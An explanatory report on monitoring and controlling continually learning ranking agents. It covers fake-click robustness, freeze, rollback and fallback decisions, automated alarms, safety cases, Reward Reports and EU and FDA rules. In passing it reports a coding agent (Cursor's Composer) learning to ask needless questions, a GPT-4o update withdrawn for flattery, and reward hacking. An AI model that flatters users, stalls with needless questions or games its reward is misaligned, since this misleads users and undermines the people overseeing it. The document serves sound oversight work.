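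Golrezaei and colleagues offer two rankers. The first needs an upper limit on the number of fake users and widens its uncertainty about each product to allow for them. The second works without that limit by running several learners side by side and sending each visitor to one of them at random. Each learner gets half as many visitors as the one before, so if there are 1,000 fake users, the tenth learner gets only about one of them. It learns slowly but reliably, and it passes its conclusions to the learners that get more visitors. The second ranker did better in simulations.

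*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranker that divides each item's records into blocks and takes the majority result in each, so that a few false clicks rarely change it. The ranker then estimates the click rate from the share of blocks with a majority of clicks. In representative tests on data from real services, it lost 91.6% less reward after 40,000 rounds than an earlier ranker designed to tolerate false clicks. The method looks less suitable for a news page with a click rate of 5%, because only about one in 30,000 blocks of nine views would have a majority of clicks, and the majority results would therefore contain almost no information.

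The main drawback of tolerant rankers is that they usually assume fixed tastes. Golrezaei and colleagues describe a fixed target that fake feedback displaces temporarily, whereas breaking news changes the target itself. Learners that track change can also handle corruption, but *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that their guarantees against corruption are weaker.

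A ranker that allows for 40 fake clicks must also discount 40 sincere ones. Those 40 fakes could account for about 17 percentage points of an item's click rate at 240 views, and half a point at 8,000. An article with a 1.65% chance of appearing would get 8,000 views in eight minutes at MSN's traffic, but would need two weeks on a site like Complex. The allowance therefore hinders ranking most on small sites, where false clicks also do the most damage.

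### Removing bad data and retraining

Deleting false records doesn't undo what the model has already learned from them. The operator has to restore a version from before the attack and retrain it on the cleaned log. If the attack pushed a good item off the page, the log may contain few real responses to that item, and only new exploration can supply more.

Cleaning is also imperfect. A detector that catches 81% of false clicks would leave about 8 of the 40, and the new item's rate would still be 8.7%. A stricter filter would catch more false clicks but also delete more sincere ones, especially from people who behave unusually.

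For a new item, it may be better to discard the whole record, which loses only 200 real views, and measure again. Showing the item to about 1,900 randomly chosen readers with established accounts would give an estimate of their click rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, and nobody would have to decide which of the original 50 clicks were real.

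## When to freeze, roll back or switch off

Engineers can take months to find out why an agent has gone wrong, and the agent keeps serving readers while they look. The operator therefore has to choose a response before knowing the cause, and switching the agent off isn't always the safest one.

### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | What it halts | What it leaves in place | When it makes matters worse |
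|---|---|---|---|
| Stop exploring | Random choices | The policy and its updates | The agent has dropped a good item and needs new data on it |
| Reduce the learning rate | Fast changes to the model | Everything learned so far, plus slower updates | Tastes have changed, or the agent has something to unlearn |
| Freeze | All updates | The current policy, including any bad lesson | The policy is already harmful, or the news is moving fast |
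| Roll back | The current policy | Changed readers, bad records and any older fault | The saved version is stale, or the learner trains on the bad records again |
| Use the fallback policy | The agent's influence on what people see | Faults in data or code that the fallback shares | The fallback is poor, or nobody has tested it |
| Stop serving | All further harm from the rankings | Effects on people who have already seen them | People depend on the service |

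Stopping exploration is right when the random draws themselves cause the harm, for example by putting an unsuitable story on a child's page. But it also cuts off the data the agent needs to correct mistaken estimates and the operator needs to evaluate other policies from the log.

A lower learning rate can stop divergence. In the earlier example, a learning rate of 0.09 and a curvature of 25 multiplied the model's error by −1.25 at each step. Halving the rate changes the multiplier to −0.125, and the error almost disappears within two steps. But a lower rate is the wrong fix when the model has learned something false, because it also slows the correction. If each update closes 10% of the gap between an estimate and the truth, the agent halves its error in seven updates, or 35 minutes on MSN's schedule. At a tenth of that rate, it needs 69 updates, or nearly six hours.

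A freeze works best early, before most of the harm has happened. If Cursor had merely frozen Composer after it learned to ask needless questions, users would have kept getting them. A frozen policy can and usually should keep exploring, because the operator will need the data for a restart.

A rollback removes the bad policy but not the records it produced. Agarwal and colleagues describe how MSN's learner recovered from a crash by loading its last saved model and replaying the events since then. If the learner had picked up a bad policy from those events, replaying them would make it learn that policy again.

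A rollback also does not undo the ranking system's effects on readers, so restoring the old policy may not restore the old feed. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people kept following accounts that the algorithmic feed had led them to, which changed what they would have seen after switching back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The estimate comes from fewer than 600 participants who ran a browser extension, and the experiment did not test the withdrawal of a faulty algorithm.

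### What a freeze cost at MSN

In Agarwal and colleagues' test at MSN, a policy trained on day 1 and then frozen had a click rate 27% lower than a fresh policy's on day 2 and 54% lower on day 3. On a site with a thousand page views a second and a 5% click rate under the fresh policy, a freeze would lose about 1.2 million clicks on the first day and 2.3 million on the second.

The true loss was probably somewhat lower, because each fresh policy had trained on data from the day of its test, which a live agent receives only as the day goes on. A news page is also close to the worst case, and a shop that sells the same furniture all year should lose much less.

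These figures also help in choosing between freezing the agent and using a fallback. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a full day of data, the learning policy finished 42% ahead of the editors' order, so the editors' order earned about 70% of the learning policy's click rate (1/1.42). In the live test, the learning policy's daily lead ranged from 18% to 55%, which puts the editors' order between 65% and 85%. The frozen policy earned 73% on day 2, which is within that range, but 46% on day 3, which is far below it. MSN could have frozen its agent for a few hours while losing few clicks, but for much longer than a day the editors' order would have been better. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different days.

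A rollback incurs the same loss immediately. A version saved yesterday is already a day stale when it returns to service.

### When uncertain evidence justifies a freeze

Suppose real harm costs ten times as much per hour as a needless freeze, and p is the probability that the harm is real. Leaving the agent alone has an expected cost of 10p, and freezing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Freezing is cheaper when

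10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

The operator therefore shouldn't wait until harm is more likely than not. At the threshold, ten freezes out of eleven would be needless.

To find p, the operator needs a prior probability of harm and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm is real than if it isn't. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 changes the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. That is above 9%, so the operator should freeze.

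| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio | Cost of harm relative to a needless freeze | Probability of harm | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 17% | 9% | Freeze |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 5% | 9% | Keep learning |
| 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 2% | 9% | Keep learning |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 51% | 9% | Freeze |
| 1% | 20 | 3 | 17% | 25% | Keep learning |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 17% | 1% | Freeze |

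In the last row, the prior alone meets the threshold. If harm is that severe, an agent with a 1% chance of causing it shouldn't be learning on live traffic.

The prior can come from the operator's own history, such as two confirmed harms in 200 weeks of service. The stake in the single-bet alarm on hides is a likelihood ratio that compares a hide rate of 3% with one of 2%. At these costs, a stake of 9.9 justifies a freeze. If the hide rate is 3%, the stake reaches 9.9 after about 1,030 sessions, compared with 1,350 for a stake of 20. Multiplying ratios from several alarms is risky. If hides give a ratio of 20 and complaints give 5, the combined ratio is 100 only when the two are independent, but annoyed readers tend to both hide items and complain.

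A freeze can become harder to justify the longer it lasts. At MSN, the second day of a freeze cost twice as much as the first. If that halves the cost ratio from 10 to 5, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 16.7%, and a probability of 16.8% barely justifies continuing the freeze. A freeze therefore needs a deadline for finding more evidence or choosing another response.

The rule also assumes that a freeze ends the harm. Suppose the agent has already learned most of the harmful behavior, so a freeze prevents only 30% of the harm. A rollback would prevent 90%, but a needless rollback would cause 1.5 times the loss of a needless freeze. A fallback policy would prevent all of it, but switching to one needlessly would cause twice the loss of a needless freeze. The table gives the expected loss per hour, counting a needless freeze as a loss of 1.

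| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Freeze | Roll back | Fallback policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.50** | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.90 |
| 17% | 1.68 | 2.01 | **1.42** | 1.66 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.25 | **1.00** |

In this example, a freeze is never the best choice, and at 17% it is worse than doing nothing. The costs are invented, but an operator can substitute its own service's figures, and should do so before an alarm sounds.

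### Letting software stop the agent

If an engineer takes 45 minutes to respond to an alarm on a site with MSN's traffic, readers make 2.7 million page views and the agent produces nine more versions in that time. Software that checks each new version can act within 300,000 views. Within about ten seconds of each completed visit, Agarwal and colleagues' system could estimate how well several policies were doing. They suggested using these estimates to roll back a policy automatically, but they described even the alerts as only planned.

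Automatic stopping has since reached production. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta withdraws input features from its advert-ranking models while the models keep training. In the cautious setting, the system removes a feature from another 1% to 2% of requests each day. If a monitored measure passes a preset limit, software can pause or reverse the withdrawal, and staff can also reverse it by hand. If the measure passes its limit on the tenth day of a withdrawal at 2% a day, 80% of requests still have the feature, and a reversal restores it to the rest without retraining.

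Gradual withdrawal also does less damage. In a live test on 50 features, it lowered performance by 0.37% during the rollout, compared with 0.83% for sudden removal, after which the models needed 7 to 10 billion extra training examples to recover. Cutting off a suspect input at once may therefore cause a second disturbance, though it may still be necessary if the input is badly wrong. Di and colleagues don't report how often the automatic pause was triggered or how often it was unnecessary. Their system also controls only the models' inputs, not what the models learn from them.

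Another Meta system relies more on limiting changes than on stopping them. In *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent changes the settings of a live recommender every three days. Each change has a maximum size, and a separate program adjusts any proposal that would exceed a fixed operating budget. On a video service, the agent's second round of changes stayed within the budget but overcorrected and brought no measurable benefit. Later rounds raised viewing sessions by 0.16%.

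A person still supervises this agent, which is practical when changes come every three days. Azhar and colleagues expect automatic checks to gradually replace that supervision.

For a fast ranker, it makes sense for software to freeze the agent and a person to decide when to restart it. A needless freeze does little harm in its first hours, but restarting too early can expose everyone to the fault again. If nobody responds to the freeze, a news page should switch to its fallback before the frozen policy goes stale. Attackers can exploit automatic freezes by sending enough false "hide" signals to stop the agent. People still need to watch for harms that no metric covers, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

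### What two health trials prepared for

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of planned responses and the faults that triggered them. It covers two phone apps that used a learning algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send a prompt, though neither app ranks anything. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, had 79 participants by the end of its trial, and each took part for 70 days. MiWaves, the app meant to reduce cannabis use, had 122, who each took part for 30 days.

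The teams sorted possible faults into three levels of severity. Red faults harm people's experience or ruin the data for research, for example when someone gets far too many prompts or the database stops saving records. They need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. They also trigger an automatic email, but engineers have more time to deal with them. Green faults need only a written record, so researchers can account for them later.

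Yellow faults can wait because fallback methods take over. Each morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days and stored it on the participant's phone. If the phone lost contact with the server, it used the latest stored schedule. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, the schedule was less personalized for later days. The first day used current data, the rest of the first two weeks used partly estimated data, and every decision after that was a coin toss. All decisions were also coin tosses if the algorithm couldn't build a schedule.

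MiWaves also fell back on a coin toss when its algorithm didn't respond. If an update failed, MiWaves kept the last policy, which amounts to an automatic freeze. Both trials left malformed records out of training.

A coin toss is a good fallback in these trials because either choice is acceptable, and the data remain useful because the probability of each choice is known. A ranker could draw at random from a short list that editors have approved. The fallback must not depend on the parts of the system most likely to fail. For example, Oralytics could keep sending prompts during a server failure because the schedule was already on the phone.

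During its trial, the Oralytics algorithm crashed twice and lost its database connection three times, for reasons the team hadn't found when it published. As more people joined, the algorithm also sent more requests for data than the main server would accept. The MiWaves algorithm crashed twice because its cloud computer ran short of memory. The MiWaves team then added memory and an alarm, which went off once later in the trial.

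Some faults produced no error message. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed fraudulent participants but the algorithm kept them on its list, so it assigned some people treatments meant for others. The team fixed this within a day. In Oralytics, the main server didn't wait long enough for the schedules and sent some participants blank ones. Staff noticed this when their dashboard showed prompts for only a few people. The algorithm was working correctly, so monitoring the algorithm alone would not have revealed the fault.

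Nearly all of these were software faults rather than unwanted learning. Both trials checked whether the algorithm was sending an unreasonable number of prompts. This check was the most like a guardrail metric, and it never found a problem. The trials are therefore good evidence that fallbacks keep a service running when software fails, but almost no evidence about whether a team would recognise unwanted learning in time.

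### The Facebook fault that took months to find

Engineers may detect a problem but not fix it quickly. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report on what Facebook's engineers called a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021, the engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook normally lowers the ranking of posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation, but the feed was distributing these posts, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

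The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022, more than four months after they first saw the surge. According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

The internal report estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed the scale. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had found inconsistencies on five occasions, that these matched small, temporary rises in internal metrics, and that the cause was a software bug with no meaningful long-term effect. Arab News' *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) reports that he also said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. His reasons were that most posts aren't eligible for demotion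 and that other protections, such as fact-checking labels, had stayed in place. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, points out that Osborne gave no data to support this.

The two accounts may partly measure different things. A 30% rise in views of a rare kind of post can be a tiny share of all views. If such posts normally make up 1 view in 1,000, the rise adds 3 views in 10,000. But that doesn't explain the estimate of half of all views, and outsiders can't settle the question without Meta's figures.

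None of these accounts attributes the failure to what a model had learned, but the failure still shows the limits of two obvious responses. Rolling back to the September 2021 version would have kept a fault that dated from 2019. A chronological feed might have avoided the broken ranking, but it wouldn't have demoted the posts either. A fallback policy therefore needs its own working copy of any safety rule the main system applies.

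### Where to look for the cause

Google's outage records suggest that the learning algorithm is usually not the main cause, though engineers may suspect it first because it is the least familiar part. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest continuous learning pipelines and found that most were not mainly about machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30% of the causes identified in 15 years of outage reviews were inherent to machine learning and 40% to systems spread over many computers. Both sources cover only outages that somebody noticed, so they may understate slow harms from learning.

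Engineers will find the cause soonest, on average, if they order the checks by the probability of finding it divided by the hours the check takes, highest first. Suppose the cause lies in the data with probability 35% (one hour to check), in the code with 35% (two hours), in the outside world with 10% (one hour) and in the learner with 20% (ten hours). Checking them in that order takes 4.6 hours on average, compared with 12.6 hours in the reverse order.

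| Where | What to check | What to do if the fault is there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing values, dropped clicks, mismatched propensities | Freeze, repair the pipeline and clean the log |
| Code | Recent releases, and whether a replay gives the same policy | Restore the earlier code if it predates the fault |
| World | Whether the reference policy's results changed too | Let the agent learn, unless an outcome is past its limit |
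| Learner | The reward, and what the policy now does differently | Change the reward and restore a version from before the lesson |

The order also matters because each check relies on the ones before it. If the hide rate rises from 2% to 3% for the learning agent and to 2.9% for the reference policy, the world has probably changed. But a faulty hide counter would produce the same result, so the engineers must rule that out first. If the reference policy stays at 2% and the data and code are sound, the learning agent is the likely cause.

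*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) uses an invented yarn shop to show how misleading the symptoms can be. Customers complain about strange search results, and revenue falls. An engineer finds that the settings are stable, the model has trained on new data and there are no server errors. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 recent searches with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. They find that warm weather has made people want lighter yarn and that the shop's best supplier of it has run out. A rollback would have restored a model suited to colder weather and would not have fixed the shortage.

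If the cause is a change in the world, the freeze itself may now be causing the harm. Checking the reference policy is quick, so on a night of breaking news the operator might do it early, provided someone also confirms that the counters work.

### Conditions for restarting

The operator should restart learning only when engineers can reproduce the fault and show that the repair removes it. A period without the fault is much weaker evidence. Meta counted five occurrences in roughly five months, or about one a month. If they came at random at that rate, an unrepaired system would still have a 79% chance of going a week without one, and about a 5% chance of going three months.

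The team also needs a version from before the fault to restart from, and a log without the bad records. MSN's event queue kept data for only seven days, so engineers who found a cause later than that would have to use the permanent log. Replaying can also be slow. MSN's learner processed about 2,000 events a second, so after a day's freeze at 1,000 visits a second, it would need another day to catch up while new visits kept arriving.

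On a busy news page, it may be better to discard the old log and start learning from scratch. In Agarwal and colleagues' replay, a new policy overtook the editors' order after 65,000 interactions. MSN would collect that many in about a minute, plus the ten-minute wait for clicks. Complex, a smaller site, would need nearly two days, so small sites have more reason to clean and keep their old logs.

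The repaired agent should return to a small share of readers while the rest stay on the fallback policy. Suppose it serves 10% of a site with 100,000 sessions a day, and the original fault raised the hide rate from 2% to 3%. The simple alarm would have a 90% chance of catching the same fault within about 2,700 sessions, or six and a half hours. That would be long enough for a fault that is present from the start. But if the agent took three weeks to develop the fault the first time, the operator should watch it for at least three weeks before returning it to all readers.

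## Showing that a changing system is still acceptable

When a repaired agent returns to full service, a regulator, a business customer or the company's own board may ask for evidence that it behaves acceptably. The usual evidence is a test of the version in use, but an agent that keeps learning can change faster than people can test each new version.

### The cost of testing every version

Suppose a violation is any choice that breaks one of the operator's rules, such as putting an adult story on a child's page. The operator wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of choices are violations. Reviewers check n randomly sampled choices and find no violations. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 reviews without a violation support the claim with 95% confidence. A test designed to allow one violation needs about 4,740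 reviews.

A policy that updates every five minutes has 288 versions a day, so testing them all would take about 860,000 reviews a day. At a minute per review, that would require about 1,800 full-time reviewers, and most results would arrive after the version had been replaced. On a small site like Complex, no number of reviewers would be enough, because each version would produce only about 120 events.

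Even 860,000 reviews wouldn't give 95% confidence that all of the day's versions were acceptable. If every version had a violation rate of exactly 0.1%, about 14 of the 288 would pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one such pass to 5% a day would take about 8,650 reviews per version, or 2.5 million in total. The test would also reject many acceptable versions. A version with a violation rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 2,995 reviews without a violation only 22% of the time.

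### Claims that outlast an update

The operator can still make claims about things that change more slowly than the policy, such as fixed limits that other software imposes on the agent. For example, a rule might prevent any item from getting more than 5% of the day's showings. Learning can't alter the rule, so the claim covers every version of the policy.

A filter that makes mistakes gives much weaker protection. Suppose it removes 99 of the 100 unsuitable items in a pool of 10,000. An agent that chose at random would show the remaining one about 0.01% of the time, but an agent that discovers that readers click it might show it 10% of the time. The operator should therefore test such a filter against the worst policy the agent could learn.

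Claims about the update process concern how reliably the release gate stops bad versions. In the robot experiment by Qin and colleagues, the gate stopped all 12 planted faults, which shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 22% of such faults. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would require testing at least 299 planted faults and stopping all of them. The difference matters when updates are frequent. If a system updates every five minutes and one version in every thousand is faulty, about 105 faulty versions reach the gate each year. A gate that misses 22% of them would let about 23 through, compared with about one for a gate that misses 1%.

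An operator can also make a claim about the average over a period. To support a claim about a whole day, reviewing 3,000 choices drawn at random from that day is enough. But an average can hide a short burst of violations. If violations make up 20% of one five-minute version's choices and the other 287 versions have none, the day's rate is only 0.07%.

Finally, the operator can promise to find and stop a fault within a stated time. On a site with 100,000 sessions a day, a fault that causes violations in 1% of sessions affects about 250 sessions if it lasts six hours. The operator can support this promise with practice drills. If the team succeeds in all twenty of twenty drills, the operator can be 95% confident that it would meet the deadline at least 86% of the time. Behdin and colleagues recommend similar tests during development, when engineers can distort rewards or observations to see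 how an agent responds.

### A safety case for a job-candidate ranker

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. The example below uses a hypothetical system that ranks job applicants for recruiters. It handles 2,000 job openings a day, shows ten applicants on the first page for each, and learns every hour from which applicants the recruiters invite to interview.

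| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Expires after | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every qualified applicant has at least a 2% chance of a first-page place | Code review and a daily check of logged propensities | A separate filter correctly identifies qualified applicants | 12 months | The filter changes, or a job attracts more than 500 qualified applicants |
| The release gate misses fewer than 1% of faulty versions | It stopped all 299 planted faults | Real faults resemble the planted ones | 3 months | The reward, inputs or learning algorithm change, or a faulty version gets through |
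| In the past 30 days, fewer than 0.1% of first pages included someone without a legally required licence | 3,000 randomly chosen pages with no violation | Reviewers recognise every violation | 30 days | A second check finds violations that the reviewers missed |
| If qualified women's chance of outranking qualified men falls from 50% to 45%, the fallback policy takes over within three days | The calculation below and 20 successful drills | Qualified men and women are equally suitable on average | 6 months | Traffic falls below 2,000 jobs a day, or a drill fails |

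The 2% minimum makes the agent keep exploring, but it also takes up places on the first page. With 100 qualified applicants, it reserves the equivalent of two of the ten places. With 500, it reserves all ten, and with more than 500, the software can't guarantee the minimum.

To test the last claim, software picks one qualified woman and one qualified man at random for each job and records who ranks higher. It uses the restarted betting alarm described earlier, with a threshold of one million. After each job, the alarm multiplies its stake by 0.9 if the woman ranks higher and by 1.1 if the man does. If the woman's chance of ranking higher falls to 45%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.0050 per job on average, so the alarm takes about 2,760 jobs on average, or a day and a third, to go off. It goes off in less than three days about 99% of the time. If the chance stays at 50%, false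 alarms come at least 500 days apart on average.

Even so, over those 2,760 jobs, about 138 of the sampled women would rank below men they would otherwise have outranked. A fall to 48% could go undetected for much longer, because this bet tends to grow only when women's chance is below about 47.5%. The safety case should state both facts so that whoever approves it knows what harm they are accepting.

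The assumptions need as much attention as the evidence. If reviewers miss half of all licence violations, 3,000 pages without a recorded violation support a limit no lower than 0.2%. If past discrimination has kept qualified women out of some jobs, the women who do apply may be stronger than the men on average, and an equal chance would then be unfair to them.

The licence claim describes the past month, and the claims about the gate and the alarm limit what can go wrong in the next month. None of them shows that the version running at a particular moment is acceptable.

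### Why successful adaptation doesn't renew the case

Suppose recruiters start inviting fewer people with gaps in their careers. The agent ranks these applicants lower, and the share of listed applicants who get an invitation rises from 10% to 12%. The agent has adapted as its designers intended. But if women have more career gaps, the same adaptation may have made the ranking unequal for women and men, and the evidence of equal treatment came from earlier versions of the agent.

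*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It surveys research on world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions and can be used, for example, to plan a robot's movements. It points out that a model may keep all the information it needs for its task but lose information it needs for safety. Two situations can have the same predicted reward but differ in which actions are safe.

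In the recruitment example, applicants returning from parental leave may get as many invitations as those with unexplained gaps. An agent trained on invitations then does no better by distinguishing between the two groups, so improving its predictions won't help the operator keep a promise not to penalise parental leave. This argument shows only that the problem can occur. The survey covers 163 works but doesn't measure how often it occurs in rankers.

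Wang and colleagues also note that a model used to evaluate a policy provides useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that policy. If a team retrains the ranker and its automatic judge on the same invitations, agreement between the two would therefore do little to renew the safety case.

Behdin and colleagues say that evaluation must continue as long as the policy keeps changing. They also suggest that a continual learner might adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. That may be true, but the operator would still need evidence that it had adapted. Their advice to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts" seems wrong for this purpose, because without version numbers nobody can tell which evidence predates a change.

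The operator can keep the evidence current with a manageable number of reviews by replacing only what has gone out of date. Reviews of rankings lose value as the policy changes, whereas a code review stays useful until the code changes. If the operator checks 100 pages a day and discards the oldest 100 reviews, it always has 3,000 from the past 30 days. Testing each of the 24 daily versions separately with 3,000 reviews would take 72,000 reviews a day.

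After a change to the reward, the older reviews no longer count. Ten days later, the operator has only 1,000 new ones, which support a limit of 0.3% if they contain no violations. If 0.3% is temporarily acceptable, the operator can make this weaker claim until the full 30 days have passed.

Repeated claims also need a stricter standard. If the true violation rate is 0.1% all year, a monthly test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system has a 46% chance of doing so at least once that year. About 5,480 reviews a month would keep the yearly chance below 5%.

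### Reward Reports

A safety case needs a record of what the operator intended and what has changed since. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose one for systems that keep changing after release. A model card, a common kind of documentation, describes a trained model at one point in time. A Reward Report is a document that the operator keeps revising, with these six sections:

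- **System details:** who runs the system and how long the current reward will be in use.
- **Optimisation intent:** what the reward measures, which other outcomes the operator watches and why the reward leaves them out, and known cases of reward hacking.
- **Institutional interface:** who the system affects and how they can contest a decision.
- **Implementation:** how the reward, data and algorithm work, including how often the system retrains.
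- **Evaluation:** what the tests found and how far they apply to live use.
- **Maintenance:** when the operator will next review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes and the reasons for them.

Gilbert and colleagues see the change log as the main difference between their template and other documentation. If a ranker updates every hour, people can't usefully write an entry for each version, but software can record the versions while staff explain changes to the reward, inputs, limits and tests. The template's review date and triggers closely match the expiry dates and voiding events in the safety case. However, the template sets no standards itself. Operators state the standards their system must meet, so they could complete the template thoroughly for a harmful ranker.

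The report also covers changes that the system causes in its surroundings. In recruitment, applicants may learn which phrases raise their ranking and rewrite their CVs to include them. Those phrases then stop distinguishing suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, even if the code and reward stay the same. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that this way of thinking is useful even for systems that were not designed as reinforcement learners, which would include Yandex's Sona.

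*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, an earlier white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), recommended making reward reports part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields. The intended readers were regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups.

Operators don't seem to have taken up the idea. The four published examples cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. The researchers who proposed the format compiled all of them, although BlenderBot's designers helped with theirs. The BlenderBot report raised a question an outsider would want answered, which is what outputs, if any, would make the designers take the chatbot offline.

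The Reward Reports website offers a template and a guide for contributors but names no operator that keeps a report on its own live system. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, writes that companies keep many of the most important systems private, so the public has to document them. Outsiders can describe a ranker's apparent purpose, but they can't keep an accurate log of changes they never see. The format is therefore still a reasonable proposal with no public evidence that it has prevented harm.

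### What the EU's AI Act requires

Regulation may give operators a stronger reason to keep such records. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among them, so the candidate ranker qualifies. The category also includes software that targets job adverts, but not ordinary rankers of news, videos or products.

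Article 15(4) (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any such feedback loops. In recruitment, a loop forms when the ranker puts men at the top, recruiters invite those they see, and the ranker learns from those invitations. The 2% minimum in the safety case would weaken this loop. The article sets no numerical limit, so the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must choose one and defend it.

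Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the act's requirements, after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a learning system and its performance if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A statement that "the model will keep learning" is probably too vague to qualify. A stronger plan would let the model's weights change every hour but fix the reward, inputs and outside limits, and state the allowed range for each performance measure. Providers of recruitment software carry out this assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the plan.

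Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still complies. According to one of the act's recitals, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring helps providers deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning after sale.

These duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them. Article 15(4) now applies to recruitment systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

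It is less clear when Articles 43 and 72 start to apply, because they fall outside the postponed sections. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, treats Article 72 as applicable since August 2, 2026 for systems in some regulated products. This probably makes little difference for a candidate ranker, because the rule that classes it as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring must check both start in December 2027. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which may leave providers only three months to use them before the requirements start.

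The amended act covers a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Suppose a private company launches a candidate ranker in 2026 and lets it learn for years without changing its code or reward. The ranker's behaviour could change completely while its design arguably stays the same. The amendment doesn't specify whether learned changes count as design changes. The exemption in Article 43(4) doesn't settle the question because it assumes an initial assessment that the older system never had.

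The amendment also makes it easier to check results for separate groups. A new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Operators of other AI systems can also use such data in some cases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

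### Large platforms and medical devices

If either law covers a large news, video or shopping recommender, it is usually the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act covers online platforms, which distribute material that their users supply. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they took effect for the first designated services in 2023. These rules generally don't cover a news page that ranks its publisher's own articles or a shop that sells only its own goods.

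At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess serious risks to society, including risks to children, elections and fundamental rights, and how their recommenders contribute to them. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A major redesign of the ranking might need its own assessment, but a routine hourly update almost certainly wouldn't.

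These platforms must also offer users a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. An operator could adapt that version as a fallback policy, but its users make a poor holdout because they chose it themselves and may differ from other users.

A candidate ranker built into a very large platform could fall under both laws. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit are then the starting point for assessing the AI system. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

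The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for changes agreed in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application for each. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The procedure covers rankers only if they count as medical devices, such as software that moves scans with signs of a stroke to the top of a radiologist's list.

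The FDA reviews the plan before the maker can rely on it, whereas in the EU the provider of a recruitment system assesses its own plan. The FDA's approach also depends on testing each update against criteria set in advance. That is practical for a few updates a year, but a system that updates every hour would need 72,000 newly labelled scans a day to test each version on 3,000. Reusing the same scans would reduce the labelling, but after thousands of attempts some versions would pass by luck.

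| Rules | Rankers covered | Who checks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Job-candidate rankers and targeted job adverts | The provider, with regulators able to investigate | Main duties from December 2, 2027 |
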